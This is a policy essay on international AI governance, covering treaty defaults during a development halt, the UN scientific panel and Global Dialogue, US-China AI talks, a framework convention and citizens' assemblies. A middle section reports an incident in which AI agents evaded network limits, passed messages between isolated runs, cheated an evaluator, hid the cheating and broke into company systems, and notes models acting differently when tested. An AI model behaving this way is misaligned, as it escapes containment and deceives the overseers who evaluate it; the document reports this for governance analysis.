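Suppose a good treaty is worth 100 points to the United States and China together. If development resumes without a treaty, the United States, which has the lead, expects 60 points and China expects 10. The treaty then adds 30 points, and if the two countries split these equally, the United States ends up with 75 and China with 25. Now suppose development stays halted without a treaty and each country expects 30 points. The treaty adds 40, and an equal split leaves each with 50. Changing the default has moved 25 points from the United States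 to China, even though the treaty and the negotiators are the same.

These numbers are invented, but they help explain why it is easier to win support for MacAskill's plan in Washington and why other countries might gain less from it. A continuing halt doesn't always produce equal shares either, because if waiting harms one country less than the other, that country can hold out for better terms.

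The two defaults also fail in different circumstances. Talks may collapse because the technical problems are very hard, which is when resuming development would be most dangerous. They may also collapse over something unrelated, such as a dispute about Taiwan, and a permanent halt would then deny people new medicines for no good reason. A government can usually end a halt that has lasted too long, though too late for those who died waiting for a treatment, but people may be unable to recover from a superintelligence that escapes control. For anyone who takes that risk seriously, this difference is a strong argument for staying halted.

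But a long halt also has security risks. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. And if two governments controlled the world's large AI chip clusters for 30 years because they could not agree on how to end the halt, they would have created centralized security as a de facto choice.

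Negotiators could choose a default between the two. If the month ended without a treaty, companies could resume developing most products, but using AI to speed up AI research would stay banned until governments agreed on rules for it. Another research note in Forethought's series argues for a similar division in international AI projects, which would limit only the most dangerous capabilities, above all those for AI research, and promote helpful ones such as forecasting. Its author is uncertain whether developers can technically separate the two kinds of capability. Inspectors would have to separate them every day, because a model that writes good hospital software can probably write good software for training its successor.

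## International bodies that advise and deliberate

During a pause, governments would need an agreed account of the facts and somewhere to negotiate. Existing international bodies partly meet both needs, but none can order a frontrunner to change what it does. They matter mainly if their work makes a binding agreement easier to reach later.

### Four steps from advice to a binding rule

Suppose AI systems in two countries begin running AI research without a person choosing the experiments, and other governments want to regulate this. Experts from many countries would first have to agree on what the systems are doing, so that ministers in Jakarta and Washington could argue from the same evidence. An intergovernmental body would then put the question on its agenda, and delegates would negotiate a text, which might require a person to approve every training run. Finally, governments would ratify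 the text and write it into national law, with penalties for companies that ignored it.

A proposal can stall at any of these steps. Governments may accept the evidence but refuse to discuss it, or discuss it every year without drafting anything. They may also sign a text that obliges them to do nothing. The main bodies that deal with AI all stop short of a binding rule for frontrunners:

| Body | What it produces | Where it stops |
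|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Annual reports and short briefs, without recommendations | Shared evidence |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | A summary of each meeting and, in 2027, some "common understandings" | Agenda, with limited negotiation in 2027 |
| AI summits and the G7 | Declarations and voluntary commitments | Negotiated texts that do not bind |
| US-China dialogue on AI | An exchange of views and a channel for reporting incidents | Agenda |
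| World AI Cooperation Organization, led by China | A founding agreement with 29 signatories | An organization without clear commitments on AI |

A treaty from the Council of Europe, a human rights organization, comes closer. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, point out that any country may join the treaty and that it could cover the development of frontier models. But each country can decide how the treaty applies to private companies, which build most of those models.

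### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue. The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on August 26, 2025.

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years and represent only themselves. Under the resolution, the UN Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 candidates, weighing expertise, geography and gender, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. Euronews (2026) reported the General Assembly's vote on the panel in February 2026, and the members first met on March 3.

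Their preliminary report came out on July 1, only 120 days later. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, takes six to seven years for each round of assessment. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes that the AI panel leaves out the role governments play in the IPCC, where they help choose questions, review drafts and approve summaries. Developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the AI panel too, but richer countries opposed any channel for political influence.

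This makes the panel faster and more independent but somewhat less authoritative, because governments can ignore a summary they never saw in draft. If they had approved it, they could not easily dispute its facts once negotiations began.

The resolution also requires the panel's reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and bars it from considering military AI. The panel could therefore describe how a model finds flaws in hospital software, but not how the same model might disable another country's missiles. Governments choosing between centralized and pluralistic security would need to understand both.

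The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but AI develops so quickly that clear evidence may arrive too late to act on. The panel gives several reasons for this delay. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly receive the results that developers choose to share. Some models can also recognize a test and behave differently during it.

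The report also describes de facto choices without using the term. Private firms produced 91 percent of notable AI models in 2025, and the panel notes that many decisions about safeguards, access and the release of new capabilities therefore "sit inside private firms".

The panel considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and points to harder tests, research into what happens inside models, and monitoring after release. These could produce evidence sooner, but governments would still have to act before it was complete. A legislative trigger addresses this more directly because legislators decide in advance how much evidence is enough.

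An annual report will also age quickly. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. The panel's next annual report is due for the Dialogue's second meeting in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page. If the trend continues for the ten months until then, AI systems will be able to complete tasks 2.7 to 5.7 times as long as they can now.

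### A brief on one incident

The panel can publish thematic briefs between its annual reports. The first was about an incident at OpenAI, and its dates show roughly how fast the panel can work.

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes what OpenAI's agents did during cybersecurity training and evaluations between May and July 2026. The agents evaded limits on their network access and passed messages between runs that OpenAI intended to isolate from one another. They also cheated an evaluator, attempted to conceal the cheating, and broke into some of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face. Nobody directed the individual steps.

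The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident database whose entry *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) is dated July 21. The panel released its brief 62 days later, on September 21. The agents' behavior had begun in May, 113 to 143 days before the brief, depending on the day it started.

Two months is quick for 40 scientists spread around the world. They drew on disclosures by both companies and on an independent investigation by the evaluator METR. But the panel's job is to synthesize existing research. The resolution gives it no power to demand a company's records, so it can start work on an incident only after someone else has disclosed enough to study.

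The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced its findings in a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). Its co-chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a goal its developers did not intend, was able to pursue that goal, and operated somewhere that did not stop it. He said all three conditions had now occurred in a real system. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was. It reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options, but recommended none of them.

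*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) criticizes the brief for treating the incident mainly as a failure of alignment rather than of corporate oversight. The distinction matters for the agenda because governments may fund research if they see a scientific mystery, but make companies pay for the damage if they see negligence. The criticism seems somewhat overstated. The panel's press release names overlooked cybersecurity practices as the immediate lesson, though it treats how developers train agents as the graver concern. Both explanations can be true, since a badly trained agent does more harm when the test it runs in is poorly secured.

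Critics have also questioned the panel's independence. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Some of these ties are hard to avoid, because those companies employ many of the people who understand frontier models. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest on an ongoing basis, but does not require the UN to publish the disclosures or explain what should happen when a conflict is serious. Publishing the disclosures and keeping members from drafting passages about their own employers or funders would be easy improvements.

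The brief did reach powerful people quickly. On September 23, two days after its release, Bengio attended a UN Security Council meeting on AI and international security. The Council is the only UN body that can impose binding obligations on every member state, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions.

### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The Dialogue is the UN's forum for governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups to discuss AI. Under the resolution, it meets once a year for up to two days, hears the panel's report, and covers topics from safety and human rights to open-source software. Like the panel, it excludes military AI. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards.

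The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first meeting in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, it drew more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. The co-chairs published their summary in September.

They found four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces. The first is that AI holds significant promise for development, provided people weigh its opportunities against its risks and countries build capacity as well as gain access. The second is that unequal computing power, data and skills affect which countries can develop and govern AI. Few governments would object to either statement, and neither would require a frontrunner to do anything. Governments still disagreed about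 the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, according to the co-chairs' summary.

Six months of preparatory consultations produced more than 1,500 written submissions, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, computing and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first.

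Governments can care about safety and still put capacity-building first. A health ministry that cannot run or test an advanced model has good reason to ask for engineers before it asks for a treaty on superintelligence. The panel also cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Those countries will have little say in any security architecture until they can judge a frontrunner's claims. But if capacity-building takes up most of a two-day meeting, delegates may have little time to discuss who should control the most dangerous systems.

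The second meeting will take place in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the co-chairs are the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, who took on the role in October. Their task is harder than their predecessors' because the resolution directs them to hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. These will inform a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to both the panel and the Dialogue. The General Assembly may also decide at that review whether the two bodies continue.

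None of these outcomes binds anyone. The panel's reports are advice, the summary is the work of two ambassadors, and the common understandings are material for a later review. Even if the General Assembly turned them into a resolution, that resolution would generally be only a recommendation to member states.

The schedule is also slow compared with the incidents it might address. The New York meeting starts 224 days after the panel's brief and 286 days after the OECD's entry on the Hugging Face incident. If AI capability doubled every six months, it would almost triple between that entry and the meeting. The panel's co-chairs can update the General Assembly up to twice a year, so governments can hear about a problem before May, but nobody has to respond to these updates.

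### AI summits and the American position

Governments have also discussed AI at a series of summits outside the UN. The first, in Britain in 2023, ended with a declaration by 28 countries and the EU on the need to develop AI safely. In Seoul the following year, countries agreed to work on common thresholds for severe AI risks and to connect their national safety institutes.

Later meetings added no firm obligations to these early commitments. When the G7, a group of large advanced economies, met in France in June 2026, AI executives joined the leaders for a working lunch. Officials had updated the group's voluntary reporting framework for AI developers only the month before, but Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders did not mention it in their texts.

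At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the United States rejected global governance of AI altogether. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, as arguing that countries would not benefit from adopting AI under "bureaucracies and centralized control". He urged other countries to adopt AI quickly, build on American technology, and pursue strategic autonomy rather than complete self-sufficiency.

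The worry about centralized control is serious, and supporters of pluralistic security share it. But rejecting a global authority does not spread power if one government can still decide who gets the technology. A country that builds its hospitals' software on American models depends on American decisions. In June, for example, the Commerce Department required export licenses for two of Anthropic's models. Tanner and colleagues describe a discussion at which speakers said many members of Pax Silica, an American-led group that works on supply chains for chips and AI, wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to frontier models.

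The United States still takes part in some forms of international cooperation. Pax Silica had 24 signatories by the end of June, and American officials attended the Geneva Dialogue at working level. The administration seems to object mainly to institutions that might constrain it, and those are the ones that could turn advice into a binding rule.

### China's position and talks with Washington

China presents itself as the supporter of global governance. It has backed a UN-led process to set up an international AI institution, and since 2025 it has promoted its own World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably be based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026. Speakers at the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe noted that no Western country and few African ones had joined, and they thought the organization was more about appearances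 than clear commitments.

It is hard to tell how much of this support would survive a real negotiation. As long as the United States refuses to accept limits, China can endorse global governance without accepting limits itself. A better test would be a specific offer, such as opening a large Chinese data center to foreign inspectors if American data centers opened at the same time.

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Their teams discussed AI again during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). President Xi Jinping then visited Washington from September 23 to 25. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) contrasts President Trump, who had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, with Xi, who said that it must develop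 under human control.

As a result of the visit, the United States and China set up a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and agreed to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes each government's wording of the agreements. The White House calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and China calls it an "AI" dialogue, but the substance is the same. On September 28, China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

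The United States and China had planned their next exchange for November. On November 11, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced the dialogue's launch. The September terms commit the two governments to talks but do not limit how either develops AI.

The incident channel may be more useful than the dialogue. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a Chinese lab and breaks into the network of an American power company. American officials might take this for an attack by the Chinese state and prepare to retaliate. With a working channel, Chinese officials could explain within an hour that the lab had lost control and pass on the technical details needed to stop the agent.

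That would shorten the notice part of the time test from weeks to hours, but only if the officials knew about the escape. OpenAI's staff knew for weeks before the public did that the company's agents had taken over a German website. Each government would therefore need a law requiring its companies to report quickly, and the two would have to agree on what counts as an incident. Otherwise, each could decide that its own embarrassing cases did not qualify.

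### A framework convention with later protocols

Cass-Beggs and colleagues, writing for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, recommend a Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges as a way to get from discussion to binding rules. A framework convention is a treaty in which countries first agree on objectives, principles and a procedure for making further decisions, then add specific obligations in protocols that they negotiate and sign one at a time. The UN's climate change convention is an example.

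The AI convention would have three objectives, which are to share the benefits of AI, reduce global risks, and make legitimate decisions about AI's future. Its members would meet in a Conference of the Parties. The paper suggests nine possible protocols, including ones on military AI, concentrations of power, and the possible emergence of AGI and sentient AI. This approach would let countries settle the urgent questions first and leave the most contentious for later, whereas MacAskill's one-month convention would take up most such questions at once.

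The first protocol would deal with public safety and security. It would sort AI systems into four tiers:

| Assessed risk to global public safety | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No coordinated international restrictions |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a license that meets common standards |
| Tolerable | Only an international joint lab may develop and run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until adequate safeguards exist |

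This would combine the two security architectures. Independent companies would keep control of most AI, while one institution would hold the most dangerous systems that anyone could build. A council would make the main political decisions, a commission would give scientific advice, an agency would set standards and monitor compliance, and another body would settle disputes.

Governments would have to decide how much risk each tier allows. Cass-Beggs and colleagues mention nuclear power as a possible model, where regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage to be below one in 10,000 per plant per year. But a limit on each system does not limit the total risk. If 400 AI systems each had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a global catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year would be about 4 percent (1 − 0.9999⁴⁰⁰). A reactor accident can be terrible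 without threatening everyone, so the protocol would need a much lower limit for each AI system, or a limit on their combined risk.

Delegates to the Global Dialogue can discuss an incident like the one at Hugging Face when they meet in May, and the co-chairs can mention it in their summary. Under a framework convention, by contrast, the Conference of the Parties could open negotiations on a reporting protocol. Once enough countries had ratified it, a member that failed to report an incident would be breaking international law, and other members could take the case to the dispute body. The conference would also be permanent, whereas the Dialogue may need a new decision from the General Assembly in 2027 to continue.

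A framework convention's flexibility makes it easier to sign but is also its main weakness. A frontrunner could join the convention and take part in its conferences but refuse to sign the safety protocol. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose letting a core group start without the others, but accept that the protocol must eventually cover every country. If the early members included the suppliers of chip-making equipment, they could put pressure on countries that refuse, for example by selling that equipment only to those that had signed.

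A framework convention could also stall after its first stage, leaving countries with principles and annual conferences but no protocols. Negotiators could reduce this risk by waiting to open the convention for signature until the safety protocol was ready. That would delay the convention, and the paper warned in 2024 that AI systems posing global risks might appear within a few years.

### Preparing a decision or replacing one

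The existing bodies arguably help prepare for a later decision. Governments that had to negotiate in a hurry would benefit if their delegates already knew one another and accepted the same basic facts. Some participants in the discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues thought the panel's report had helped move the UN's attention beyond capacity-building to safety and security. More than one saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for governments in the global South to influence AI governance. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) likewise calls the Dialogue a rare opportunity as other avenues for cooperation narrow.

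Meetings can also give governments an excuse not to decide. A minister who faces demands for action can point to the panel's next report, and then to the next Dialogue. Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" when the preliminary report came out (UN News, 2026), but the UN has scheduled nothing for them to decide until September 2027. Other participants in the same discussion found the Geneva talks abstract.

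Which effect is stronger depends on what governments would do if these bodies did not exist. The United States rejects global governance anyway, so the Dialogue is probably not delaying a treaty that would bind the leading American companies. Countries such as Brazil, Kenya or South Korea could lose more. They have few officials who understand frontier AI, and the weeks spent preparing for meetings in Geneva or New York leave those officials less time to draft a convention with like-minded countries or bargain jointly for access to models.

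The best evidence of preparation would be something negotiators could use in a crisis, such as a draft treaty, an agreed definition of an incident, or a rule for calling a meeting. The Dialogue has not yet produced any of these. The 2027 consultations could produce the meeting rule fairly easily. Governments could agree that whenever AI agents break into systems in another country without human direction, ministers will meet within 14 days of the panel's brief. If this rule had existed in September 2026, ministers would have met by October 5, about seven months before the New York Dialogue.

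Such a rule would give companies and governments more reason to lobby the panel's members, because a brief from the panel could trigger a meeting of ministers. Starting the 14 days when the incident is publicly disclosed would avoid this, but ministers might then meet before the facts were clear.

The United States and China could still stay away. Participants in the discussion expected little from the General Assembly unless the two countries cooperated on something specific, such as responding to incidents involving open-weight models. The new incident channel gives the two governments a place to start. If they agreed on what to report and how soon, other countries could adopt the same terms in their own laws, and a future protocol could make them binding.

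## Citizens' assemblies and other public deliberation

The delegates at these talks represent governments, and hardly any voters chose those governments for their views on superintelligence. Polls give a rough idea of what the public wants. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which between 55 and 77 percent of American adults, depending on the wording, said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. But people answer a poll in seconds, and these results don't show whether the same people would still want a slowdown if China kept going, or would accept Chinese inspectors in American data centers if a slowdown required them.

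A citizens' assembly gives a small group time to work through such trade-offs. Organizers choose residents by lot so that the group resembles the wider population. Members hear evidence, discuss it and recommend what an authority should do. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, count more than 1,000 assemblies and similar forums worldwide.

### How an assembly works

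Whoever sets an assembly's question has a lot of influence over the result. Snohomish County, in the US state of Washington, asked its assembly in spring 2026 how local government should use AI. A Swiss assembly in November 2025 was given only the topic of AI, and its members chose the issues themselves. The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, ran the Swiss assembly with the University of Geneva and describes the process in detail in *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026).

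The Swiss statistical office then supplied 7,000 random addresses in the French-speaking regions for recruiting members. Of the people who received a letter, 734 answered a survey about AI, and 177 of those were willing and able to attend for four days. The organizers drew 40 members from this group with a weighted lottery, which adjusts each volunteer's chance of selection to correct for imbalances among the volunteers. For example, if graduates make up half of the volunteers but should hold 40 percent of the seats, each graduate has two-thirds of a non-graduate's chance of selection.

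The weighting partly worked. People who placed themselves at the right-hand end of the political scale made up 11.2 percent of survey respondents, 6.8 percent of volunteers and 8.1 percent of the final group. But a lottery can correct only for traits the organizers measure. Only 2.5 percent of the people invited volunteered, and they may have differed from everyone else in ways no questionnaire covered, such as how much they trust institutions.

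The 40 members met over two weekends. On the first day they agreed on rules for discussion, heard an introduction to AI from a professor at the center, and questioned two members of parliament from different parties. On the second day they heard more experts, then worked in small groups, which produced eight clusters of issues. They cut these to five on the third day. On the last day they drafted proposals, debated them together, and voted on which to keep, while the staff edited the text on a screen everyone could see.

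The result was 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. In an exit survey, members rated the center's neutrality 9.8 out of 11. They also reported viewing AI more favorably than before.

No authority had to respond to the proposals, and none had promised to. The organizers describe them as a "working basis" for further debate. The Snohomish assembly was more closely connected to government. According to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), its 29 members wrote 35 recommendations, and county council members said they would consider adopting them into law. A stronger arrangement would require the council to vote on each recommendation by a fixed date and publish its reasons for any rejection.

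### Deliberative polls

A deliberative poll has much the same elements as a citizens' assembly, but its purpose is to measure how opinions change, not to produce joint recommendations. Each participant fills in the same questionnaire before and after the discussions. Often a control group also answers it both times without taking part in the discussions. Suppose support for a pause rises from 50 to 62 percent among participants and from 50 to 55 percent in the control group. News events could explain the five points that both groups gained, so the best estimate of the effect of deliberation is seven points.

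The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a poll on AI agents, which are systems that plan and act for their users. The poll took place in the same month as the Swiss assembly and brought together 503 people from the United States and India online. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part in the project. Academics and nonprofits checked the briefing materials for balance, and some also answered participants' questions.

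Participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. During deliberation they were somewhat open to the riskier uses if there were privacy safeguards or if users had to approve an action before the agent completed it. They also wanted agents to ask about cultural norms rather than assume them. The lab's announcement describes these views but gives no percentages, so it is hard to tell how many people changed their minds. It also mentions no commitment by the companies to follow the results.

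The lab has run other polls on AI. Its *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2024]* (2024) covers 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, who discussed how chatbots should treat their users. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that in October 2025 the lab asked 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado about Colorado's AI act, and compared them with control groups. By June 2026, Colorado had repealed and replaced the act.

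Deliberative polls produce more reliable percentages than citizens' assemblies because they include more people. If 55 percent of a country would support a proposal after hearing the evidence, supporters would fail to get a majority in nearly a third of purely random groups of 40, about 13 percent of groups of 150, and about 1 percent of groups of 500. A narrow vote in a small assembly is therefore weak evidence of what the public would want. However, assembly members can write a compromise or attach conditions that no questionnaire offered them, which matters more when the options are still unclear.

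### What the public has been asked so far

No assembly in 2026 appears to have taken up superintelligence, a pause in AI development, or how far power over AI should be concentrated. The exercises so far have mostly concerned how people and public offices should use existing AI. The Snohomish exercise dealt with county services, and The Daily Universe's *Utah Common Ground leads public forums on AI policy making* describes a pilot program of local forums. A University of Edinburgh report, *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI, says report* (2026), made recommendations to the Scottish and UK governments in June, including holding an assembly.

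The assembly made work one of its five issues but did not include loss of control, though members asked in their preamble for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions autonomously. Indifference doesn't seem to be the reason. In the Swiss survey, 63 percent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, compared with 59 percent for job losses. It may be easier for 40 people to write a proposal about retraining than one about superintelligence, particularly if nobody has briefed them on the options. Organizers who want an answer on the security architecture will probably have to ask for one directly.

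### Designs for a global assembly

A national assembly cannot speak for people in other countries who will live with the same AI systems. In 2024 the Iswe Foundation and Connected by Data, a British nonprofit that campaigns for a public say over data and AI, set out five designs for global deliberation. Each design needs its results to go to an institution with some power. The table lists the most obvious candidates.

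| Design | Where it could attach | What that institution could do |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens review the results of AI summits and scientific reports | The government hosting the next summit | Put the citizens' objections on the agenda |
| An independent global assembly on AI | The UN General Assembly | Vote on the recommendations, though without binding anyone |
| Dialogues spread across many countries | National parliaments and local councils | Legislate at home |
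| An online process that collects and combines views | AI companies | Change their models' rules |
| AI questions added to deliberations that others already run | Whoever commissioned each deliberation | Respond within its existing powers |

The last design is the cheapest, because the organizers already have members and a budget. For example, the European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience* reports on a panel that met for three sessions. A panel like that could spend one session on AI, but that is very little time for a question as hard as who should control superintelligence.

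Connected by Data and its partners have since combined several of these ideas in a "citizens' track", which they launched at a roundtable in Geneva on July 7, 2026, during the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Connected by Data, 2026). Davies explains in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* that local and national assemblies would feed into international meetings through "docking points", where officials would have to hear and consider citizens' conclusions. The next Global Dialogue and the 2027 AI summit in Geneva are the obvious places for these. Connected by Data's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) also suggests asking the UN's scientific panel to fill gaps in the evidence on public views.

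The proposal has sensible logistics, but its docking points lead to bodies that cannot bind a frontrunner. A docking point at the EU's AI Office, which can restrict a model, would be more useful, as would one at the new regulator that several bills would create in the US Commerce Department. That regulator could be required to publish a reply to an assembly's findings before it set its rules on internal use.

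Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, joined two colleagues in 2023 in calling for a global assembly alongside local ones, in *Fortune*. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she now concedes that there may not be enough time for a full global assembly and proposes a faster design with three tiers. In the first, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do, and models would turn the answers into a draft constitution within months. In the second, people would discuss that draft with one another online. In the third, local and national assemblies would lead to a global one, which could amend or replace the earlier text.

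Some evidence suggests that the first tier is feasible. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a model on principles from about 1,000 Americans, and in some areas it was less biased than the standard model. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries in one week. But a small internal team, with advice from outside experts and Claude itself, wrote the constitution that the company published for its Claude models in January 2026. OpenAI funded ten teams in 2023 to develop ways of gathering public input. Landemore, who advised the program, says the program never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support.

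Landemore admits several problems with the first tier. Chatbot users aren't representative of humanity, and an investigation by The Economist found that models' values were often more extreme than those of the average person in any of the 88 countries it compared them with. The resulting constitution would have moral weight, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but no court could enforce it. A company could fairly ask its users about a chatbot's manners, but its conflict of interest means it should not run the consultation on whether it may build superintelligence.

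Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, propose that a global assembly independent of companies and governments should help decide how fast AI advances. They compare the AI race to a "stag hunt", where everyone does best by cooperating but will cooperate only if they trust the others to do so. Suppose two countries each get 10 points if both slow down, 6 for racing whatever the other does, and nothing for slowing down alone. Slowing down then earns more on average than racing if the other country is more than 60 percent likely to slow down too. Landemore and Tang think cooperation needs verification and a witness that every side finds credible.

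An assembly might be that witness, and leaders might hesitate to break a public promise to it. Whether that would be enough depends on the payoffs. If a country could get 12 points by racing while its rival slowed down, it would race even if it trusted its rival completely. MacAskill's decisive strategic advantage is such a payoff. Leaders who believed it was possible would need inspections and penalties as well as a witness. Reassurance alone might be enough for leaders who feared that racing would be disastrous for everyone.

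### What an assembly should decide

*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) separates four tasks that people often group together. Assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes dangerous information. An emergency response also has to be fast, so an assembly should set limits on it in advance and leave officials to act within them, and can judge afterwards whether they did.

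In the case of AI, an assembly could let officials suspend a model for 30 days without a court order but forbid them to read its users' conversations. After the cryptography disclosures of December 2026, another assembly could have reviewed whether the companies and the NSA were right to keep the talks secret for months, which would not have required understanding the attack.

In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) proposes a similar division, in which the public sets values and priorities and experts work out how to implement them. Rose would also leave issues "beyond public view", such as national security, to experts. That exception is too broad for AI, because governments could use it to leave most of the choice between centralized and pluralistic security to experts.

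Suppose a group of allied governments plans to build AGI in a single guarded project, and invites a country whose factories make equipment that the project needs. The project can't go ahead without it. The government convenes an assembly to advise on whether to join. Experts give the following estimates, invented here, for the next ten years:

| Outcome | If the country joins | If it stays out |
|---|---|---|
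| A catastrophic attack or accident | 2% | 5% |
| A small group takes permanent control | 4% | 1% |

Joining reduces one danger and increases the other. Let *w* be how bad permanent control by a small group is, compared with a catastrophe. Joining is the better choice if

2 + 4*w* < 5 + *w*

which is true if *w* is less than 1. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would be worse than permanent rule should want to join, and someone who thinks the opposite should want to stay out. An engineer has no special authority over *w*. A cross-section of the people who would have to live under the project has a much better claim to set it.

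The members could also attach conditions. If they judged permanent control to be twice as bad as a catastrophe, they would reject the project as planned. But they would accept it if rules such as an expiry date or a veto for each member country brought the chance of permanent control below 2.5 percent. The government could take that figure into the negotiations, and independent experts could judge whether the final text met it.

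Facts and values don't separate completely, however. If the chance of catastrophe outside the project were 3 percent rather than 5, joining would make sense only for people who put *w* below one-third. Experts who wanted a particular result could get it by adjusting an estimate that no member could check. The assembly should therefore hear from experts who disagree, and learn which estimates would change its answer if they were different. Members may also refuse to put a number on tyranny, in which case a ranking of acceptable and unacceptable terms would be more useful than a value for *w*.

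### From recommendation to law in France

The French Citizens' Convention for Climate is the best-known test of what happens after a citizens' assembly makes its recommendations. President Emmanuel Macron announced it in April 2019, after the yellow vest protests, which had begun over a fuel tax. It was asked to find ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favor of having citizens chosen by lot govern AI, notes that the convention's 150 members met for seven long weekends and produced 149 proposals.

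Macron had promised to send the proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. The members submitted them on June 21, 2020. Eight days later Macron accepted 146 and rejected three, including a lower speed limit on motorways and a tax on dividends.

Ministries then turned the proposals into a bill, industries lobbied against parts of it, and parliament amended it. The members had wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the Climate and Resilience Act, which became law in August 2021, set the limit at two and a half hours. Macron had also agreed to a referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution, but it never took place because the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording. In February 2021 the members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated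 their proposals.

*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* puts the share of proposals now in policy at more than 60 percent. Such counts depend on how much of a proposal must survive for it to count as adopted. The flight ban could be considered a success because it exists, or a failure because most of the routes the members meant it to cover are still open.

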